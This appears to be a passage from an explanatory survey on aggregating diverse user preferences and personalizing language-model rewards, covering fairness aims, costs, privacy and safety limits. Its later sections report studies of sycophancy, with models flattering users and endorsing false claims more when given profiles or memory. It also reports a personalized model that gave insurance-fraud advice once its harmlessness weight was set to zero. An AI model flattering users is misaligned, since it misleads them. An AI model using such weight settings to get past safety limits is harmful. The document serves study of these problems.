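With only A and B available, the largest regret is 2 for A and 1 for B, so the rule picks B. Adding C, which nobody would choose for the whole population, raises type 1's regret to 3 with A and 4 with B, so the rule switches to A. Comparing regret across types also requires a common reward scale. If type 2's rewards were only 40 percent as large, its regret with A would be 0.8, and the rule would pick A even without C.

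Some aims balance the average reward against inequality. Ge and colleagues study risk-adjusted welfare, which is the average reward minus α times the standard deviation across people. In Halpern and colleagues' example with α = 0.5, the equal response scores 2 and the unequal one 1.5. Estimating the standard deviation requires more than one ordinary comparison per person. Under Ge and colleagues' bounds, halving the error requires four times as many people for average welfare and 16 times as many for risk-adjusted welfare.

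A large penalty on inequality can hurt everyone. Suppose one response gives each person a reward of 1, and another gives half of them 2 and the other half 6. Everybody prefers the second response. Its average is 4 and its standard deviation is 2, so at α = 2 it scores 0, below the first response's score of 1.

Ge and colleagues avoid the theorem about weighted averages only by assuming that rewards are weighted sums with no added constant, so a response whose features are all zero is worth zero to everyone. But the zero of a feature is often arbitrary. Suppose Maya, Lena and Tom weigh detail and warmth differently. Response A's lowest reward among them is 1.6 and B's is 1.4, so a max-min rule picks A. If the detail scale began at 5 instead of 0, everyone would still make the same choices, but the lowest rewards would be 2.6 for A and 3.6 for B, so the rule would pick B. The average gap between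 A and B is 0.5 in both cases. Named value dimensions don't solve the problem unless their zero marks something meaningful, such as a minimum standard that everyone accepts.

Nash welfare, which is unrelated to Nash learning, multiplies people's rewards instead of adding them. In the earlier example, the equal response wins by 2 × 2 = 4 to 3 × 1 = 3. Multiplying one person's rewards by a constant multiplies the score of every response equally, so this aim needs no common scale. But it needs a meaningful zero, and all rewards must be positive. The aims therefore make different demands on the data:

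| Aim | Can adding a constant to one person's rewards change the choice? | Can multiplying one person's rewards change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | No | Yes |
| Smallest largest regret | No | Yes |
| Highest lowest reward | Yes | Yes |
| Average minus inequality | Yes | Yes |
| Nash welfare | Yes | No |
| Shares in proportion to favorites | No | No |

Learning people's rewards more accurately doesn't remove these demands. A mixture or a personal reward model can recover everyone's reward differences exactly without determining whose loss is larger. Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice of aim is a social and political question as well as a technical one.

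### Proportional representation

Proportional aims are appealing because they don't require comparing one person's gain with another's loss, as the last row of the table shows. Under such an aim, the policy produces each response in proportion to how many people like it best.

Win rates aren't enough for this aim either. With only two responses that start out equally likely, a model trained on a single reward at β = 1 already produces each in proportion to its win rate. In the opening example, it would produce A 54.9 percent of the time, but 75 percent of people prefer A. In the uniform population with the same win rate, everyone prefers A. Win rates can differ from the share of people who prefer each response because some votes are noise. Methods that match win rates, such as pairwise calibration, share this limitation unless the developer first separates lasting preferences from noise.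 Mixtures and personal rewards can do this if the data record who made each choice.

Proportional representation can also greatly reduce average welfare. For example, with 99 equally large groups and 100 responses, each group might have its own favorite, worth 1 to its members and 0 to everyone else, while the remaining response is worth 0.9 to everybody. A policy that produces the groups' favorites in equal proportions gives an average welfare of about 0.01, whereas always producing the remaining response gives 0.9. Alipour and Goyal prove that picking a random person's favorite can reduce average welfare, relative to the best response, by a factor nearly as large as the number of responses.

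Giving a group its fair share of answers also does not guarantee its members a good answer. In the original offensive-response example, even the people who find B offensive see it 90 percent of the time. The average welfare is −0.04, compared with 0.5 if the model always wrote A. Halpern and colleagues see more value in drawing from several policies when people use a model repeatedly, especially for creative work, because doing so keeps the model from repeating a few popular answers.

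Showing several responses at once avoids the lottery. Ge and colleagues define top-choice welfare as the average reward when each person takes the best response from a set. In the summary example, offering both a short and a long summary gives the three types rewards of 4, 4 and 0, an average of 2.67, compared with 1.33 for the best single length. Maximizing top-choice welfare favors variety but doesn't guarantee any group a proportional share, and people who like medium summaries get nothing from this pair. Finding the best set also requires detailed knowledge of how tastes vary. With five features, rewards of at most 1 and an allowed error of 0.1, the proof uses roughly the first 100 moments of the distribution of tastes, far more than a realistic dataset could estimate.

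### Whether separate policies remove the need to aggregate

If every user had a separate policy, many of these conflicts would disappear. Readers who like short summaries would lose nothing when others got long ones. Each policy would depend on only one person's reward, so the reward's zero point would make no difference, and its scale would affect only how strongly training favored that person's preferred answers.

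But the developer can do this only after learning what the user wants. A new user gets a default policy, and choosing it means combining the preferences of possible users. Even later, a developer who is unsure of a user's type has to weigh the possible mistakes. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that someone likes long summaries and a 20 percent chance they like short ones. A long summary has an expected reward of 3.2, and a medium one has 1. A developer who cared only about the worst case would choose medium, because it gives 1 to either type while a long summary may give 0. So a developer who is unsure about one person has to choose between the average and the worst case, just as they would for a population that disagrees.

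Training personal rewards also involves aggregation, because everyone's reward is built from the same basis functions. A developer limited to five functions has to choose which differences between people to represent. Fitting the functions to all comparisons favors tastes that are common or that belong to people who supply a lot of data. The developer could instead decide that other people's errors matter more, and give extra weight to those whose choices the model predicts badly.

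Some standards, such as truth and safety, still have to be the same for everyone. A user's own reward can't set them, because they exist to limit what that user's preferences can change. An answer can also affect people who never asked for it, such as the readers of a message the model helped write. Maximizing the user's reward leaves out those readers' own preferences, however accurately the developer has learned that reward.

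## What personalization costs in computation, privacy and safety

A separate policy for each user would settle many conflicts between people, but a developer would have to train, store and run every one. The developer would also need a record of what each user likes. A policy trained to please one person may learn to flatter them.

### What each design trains, stores and runs

A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Separate copies for a million users would need 16 million gigabytes. Giving each user a small add-on of 1.5 million parameters instead would need about 3,000 gigabytes in total. If each user had only five weights, the weights for all million users would fit in 20 megabytes.

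Training and running costs depend on how many models a design uses. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, counted them for several designs that serve K value dimensions. The first two rows are added for comparison, with K types in the second:

| Design | Trained in advance | Run for each response |
|---|---|---|
| One shared policy | 1 policy | 1 policy |
| One policy per type | K policies | 1 policy |
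| One policy per dimension, parameters averaged | K policies | 1 merged policy |
| One policy per dimension, outputs combined | K policies | K policies |
| Unchanged model guided by separate rewards | K reward models | 1 model and K reward models |
| Unchanged model guided by one reward that reads the weights | 1 reward model | 1 model and 1 reward model |

MPO, by Wang and colleagues, belongs in the fourth row. It avoids repeated reinforcement learning, but adding a dimension means calculating the weights again.

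PARM, the method in the last row, can use a reward model much smaller than the model it guides. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter reward model guided a 65-billion-parameter model, adding about 11 percent to the parameters in use. In another test, generating 512 tokens took 39 seconds with PARM and 48 seconds with a method that uses three separate reward models.

The saving disappears when the reward model is as large as the model it guides. When Chen and colleagues tested PAD, guidance raised generation time from 120 to 256 seconds and memory from about 17 to 34 gigabytes. Generating ten complete responses and keeping the best took 1,250 seconds. A policy trained in advance would have taken about as long to generate a response as the unguided model.

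User weights also make testing harder. PREC limits the number of policies to what a manufacturer can validate, but one model with adjustable weights can behave like a different policy for every user. Even in steps of 0.1, five weights that add up to one can be set in 1,001 ways.

### Rewards for unfinished text

Guided generation needs a score for each possible next token before the response is complete. Ordinary reward models learn from finished responses, and a fragment can be hard to judge. The fragment "This mushroom is safe to eat" may be a dangerous mistake or the start of "This mushroom is safe to eat only after long cooking."

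One solution is to finish the response for every candidate token and score the results. With ten candidates at each step, a 128-token response would require about 81,000 extra tokens. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, compared their own method with one that looks only 20 tokens ahead (Transfer-Q) and one that scores the fragment as if it were complete (ARGS). GPT-4 judged each method's responses against those of a model trained with DPO:

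| Method | Time for 128 tokens | Wins against DPO | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 7.7 seconds | 24% | 71% |
| Transfer-Q | 130.5 seconds | 31% | 64% |
| GenARM | 7.3 seconds | 48% | 45% |

GenARM's reward model is itself a language model, π_r, and a response's reward is the sum of the log probabilities it gives to each token:

r(x, y) = log π_r(y₁ | x) + log π_r(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

Training uses ordinary comparisons and raises the chosen response's total reward above the rejected one's, so nobody has to label individual tokens. To write the next token, the method multiplies the original model's probability for each candidate by the reward model's probability, π_r, raised to the power 1/β. Suppose the original model gives two candidates 70 and 30 percent, and the reward model gives them 20 and 80 percent. At β = 1, the products are 0.14 and 0.24, so after rescaling, the second candidate's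 probability rises from 30 to 63 percent.

Xu and colleagues prove that this form can represent any reward, apart from a constant for each prompt, which comparisons can't determine. But comparisons provide information only about the total reward for a complete response, and with limited data that total can be divided among the tokens in many ways. A reward model can therefore rank finished responses well but guide generation badly, as Rezk and colleagues found with personal rewards.

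### How deployed assistants personalize

Companies can avoid a second model by putting information about the user into the prompt. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) describe memory features that condense past conversations into a few important details. They also report that Google's Gemini can use a user's web search history, and that the Meta AI app uses activity from Facebook and Instagram.

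These disclosures describe information that the model reads, not a reward fitted to each user. Companies may do more than they disclose, but memory and instructions have the practical advantage of needing no training for each user.

Reading a long history takes computation. Jain and colleagues' 38 participants produced an average of 34,416 tokens of conversation in two weeks. To use the full history, a model would have to process all of those tokens, far more than a one-paragraph profile contains.

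### What a preference record gives away

Both memory and personal rewards need a record of which choices or messages came from the same person. Replacing names with codes doesn't make the record anonymous, because the prompts may mention an employer, an illness or a town.

Even ordinary conversations can reveal a user's beliefs. Jain and colleagues had two models infer participants' political views from two weeks of their chatbot use, then asked the participants how accurate each model's inferences were. For Claude Sonnet 4, 45 percent of participants rated them at least somewhat accurate, compared with 71 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini.

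That experiment used whole conversations, which contain much more information than a few user weights. But weights can reveal beliefs too, if people with different beliefs tend to have different weights. Suppose two equally large political groups differ by one standard deviation in their average value of one weight, and the weight follows a bell curve in each group. Someone who knows a person's weight can then guess their group correctly 69 percent of the time. With five independent weights that each differ by this much, they can guess correctly 87 percent of the time.

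Weights can also identify people. If each of five weights were equally likely to take any of ten values, independently of the others, about 99 percent of people in a group of 1,000 would have a unique combination. Real weights are less evenly spread, and estimates from a few choices are noisy, so this calculation overstates the risk for a new user.

The weights have no meaning without the shared functions, but this gives limited protection. Someone who knew the politics of a few hundred users could look for patterns in their weights and use any they found to guess the politics of everyone else.

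A developer who only wants a better policy for the whole population needs much less data that links judgments to the same person. Shirali and colleagues' correction to DPO uses pairs of judgments from the same person, so the developer could give each pair a new random code. Nobody could then use the codes to reassemble a person's full record.

### Training from anonymized feedback

Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, remove the links between annotators' choices entirely. They tested their method, P3L, on simulated driving and robot tasks, not on language models. It has four steps:

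1. Train an encoder to turn each recorded movement into a list of numbers, without using preferences.
2. For each anonymous comparison, subtract the rejected movement's numbers from the chosen one's.
3. Find the main directions in which these differences vary, and keep each direction and its reverse.
4. Ask a new user for some comparisons, give more weight to the directions that predict them well, and train a policy on the resulting reward.

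The directions in step 3 mostly describe how the movements vary rather than how people disagree, so this doesn't contradict the theorem that one anonymous comparison per person can't reveal how widely tastes vary. Reversing a choice flips the sign of a difference but leaves it on the same line, so choices affect the directions only through the average difference. If the recorded cars differed mainly in speed, speed would be the first direction even if no annotator cared about it. The new user's answers are then needed to determine which directions matter.

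Kalra and colleagues also built a version that knows who made each choice. In a simulated kitchen, where each user wanted the robot to do one particular task, the two versions compare as follows:

| Possible tasks | Accuracy with identities | Accuracy without | Robot's success with identities | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 90.4% | 83% | 33% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 82.7% | 80% | 24% |
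| 4 | 78.4% | 72.2% | 66% | 5% |

With three tasks, removing identities lowered accuracy by less than 2 points but cut the robot's success rate by more than two thirds. The version without identities was only slightly better than a single shared reward, which succeeded 27, 18 and 0 percent of the time. It did well on a simpler reaching task, where its accuracy matched that of the version with identities.

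P3L protects annotators' privacy more than users' privacy. Each new user still has to supply comparisons that the system links to them, and needs a newly trained policy.

### When approval rewards flattery

People sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to exploit this, which can occur without personalization. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

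A personal reward can make the problem worse because opposite opinions no longer cancel out. Suppose everyone values accuracy at 1 and agreement with their own view at 2, and people are evenly split on a political question. People choose an accurate answer that contradicts one side over an inaccurate one that supports it 61 percent of the time, so a shared reward favors the accurate answer. But people on the contradicted side choose the inaccurate answer 73 percent of the time. With a small β, a policy trained on one of their personal rewards would give the inaccurate answer almost every time.

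How much people reward agreement depends on the dataset. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far responses in three datasets validated the user. People chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 points in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

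An average near zero can hide some people who consistently prefer agreement and others who prefer correction. A personal reward would learn whichever preference its user has. The study didn't examine individual annotators or train models on the data, so it can't show how many people this would affect.

Criteria written in words can also lead a model to agree with users inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, and some of the rules rewarded responses that "validate their views." They chose 20 values likely to have this effect and trained a small model on rules that either emphasized or suppressed each one. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of tests when the rules emphasized the values and in 36.9 percent when the rules suppressed them. For 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

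### Experiments with profiles and histories

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested whether personal information makes finished models more sycophantic. They wrote 3,298 messages that invited 14 models to agree with doubtful claims, each tailored to an invented person. Before each message, the models read different kinds of background:

| Background | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
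| Matching profile | +6.97 points |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.53 points |
| Matching profile, then a long science and math conversation | +2.42 points |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Long science and math conversation only | −1.45 points |

All 14 models agreed more when they had the user's profile, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different person's profile changed little, so the effect depends on the profile matching the user. The messages were designed to elicit flattery, so these figures don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

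In a study using real people's histories, Jain and colleagues asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, and a language model checked whether each response pointed out any wrongdoing by the user. Memory profiles increased overly agreeable advice by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini. They had no significant effect on GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. Some of the increase may come from having any earlier conversation, since synthetic conversations unrelated to the user increased such advice by 9 percent for Gemini and 15 percent for Llama.

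The model's political explanations also moved toward a participant's views, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, but only when it had inferred those views correctly. More accurate inferences about users can therefore make a model reinforce their opinions more.

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found a similar effect in debates. Models given personal information were more open to the user's opinion in 70.4 percent of comparisons with a generic condition, where 50 percent would mean no effect. In a closer test of one model, demographic details alone increased openness. But openness isn't always a fault, because the user may have made a good argument.

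Memory can also lead a model to agree that it remembers something about the user when its memory contains no such record. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for this mistake.

All these experiments put personal information in the prompt, and none trained a reward on one person's choices. A direct test would compare how often responses endorse a person's false claims when they are generated using that person's own reward, a stranger's reward and a shared reward.

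### Keeping personalization within limits

Defenders of personalization reply that developers can let users change an answer's style but not its facts. Developers could fit personal weights only to traits such as length and formality, and use the shared reward for accuracy.

However, some styles affect content. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) showing that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Length and formatting are safer to personalize than warmth or supportiveness.

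Hannah Rose Kirk, who later led the PRISM project, and her colleagues proposed broader limits in *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023). Under their proposal, governments or international bodies set restrictions for all models, organizations add their own rules, and users can adjust what remains. Similarly, under OpenAI's October 2026 update to its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, models should serve what people value, usually as expressed in their instructions, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. Honesty is among the document's five main values, so a user's enjoyment of flattery isn't enough to justify it.

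Such limits need a technical implementation that users can't override by changing their weights. When Lin and colleagues set the weight on harmlessness to zero, PARM gave advice on committing insurance fraud. Requiring a minimum weight may not be enough. Suppose harmlessness must have a weight of at least 0.3, and a dangerous response scores 4 points lower than a safe one on harmlessness but 2 points higher on helpfulness. With a weight of 0.3 on harmlessness and 0.7 on helpfulness, the dangerous response still scores 0.2 points higher overall.

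A stricter method removes responses that break a shared rule before the personal reward ranks the rest. This requires a reliable check for violations, which is easier to build for poison recipes than for subtle flattery. In less clear cases, the developer can limit the size of the personal reward. If it always lies between −0.5 and 0.5, it can change the difference between two responses' total rewards by at most 1. An accurate answer that leads by 3 points on the shared reward then keeps a lead of at least 2, whatever the user's weights.

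Neither method helps when the personal information is in the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that assistants summarize profiles differently or leave them out when a question calls for factual correction. The assistant would have to recognize such questions. For example, a user's dietary preferences should influence a recipe but not an answer about whether their diet cures cancer.
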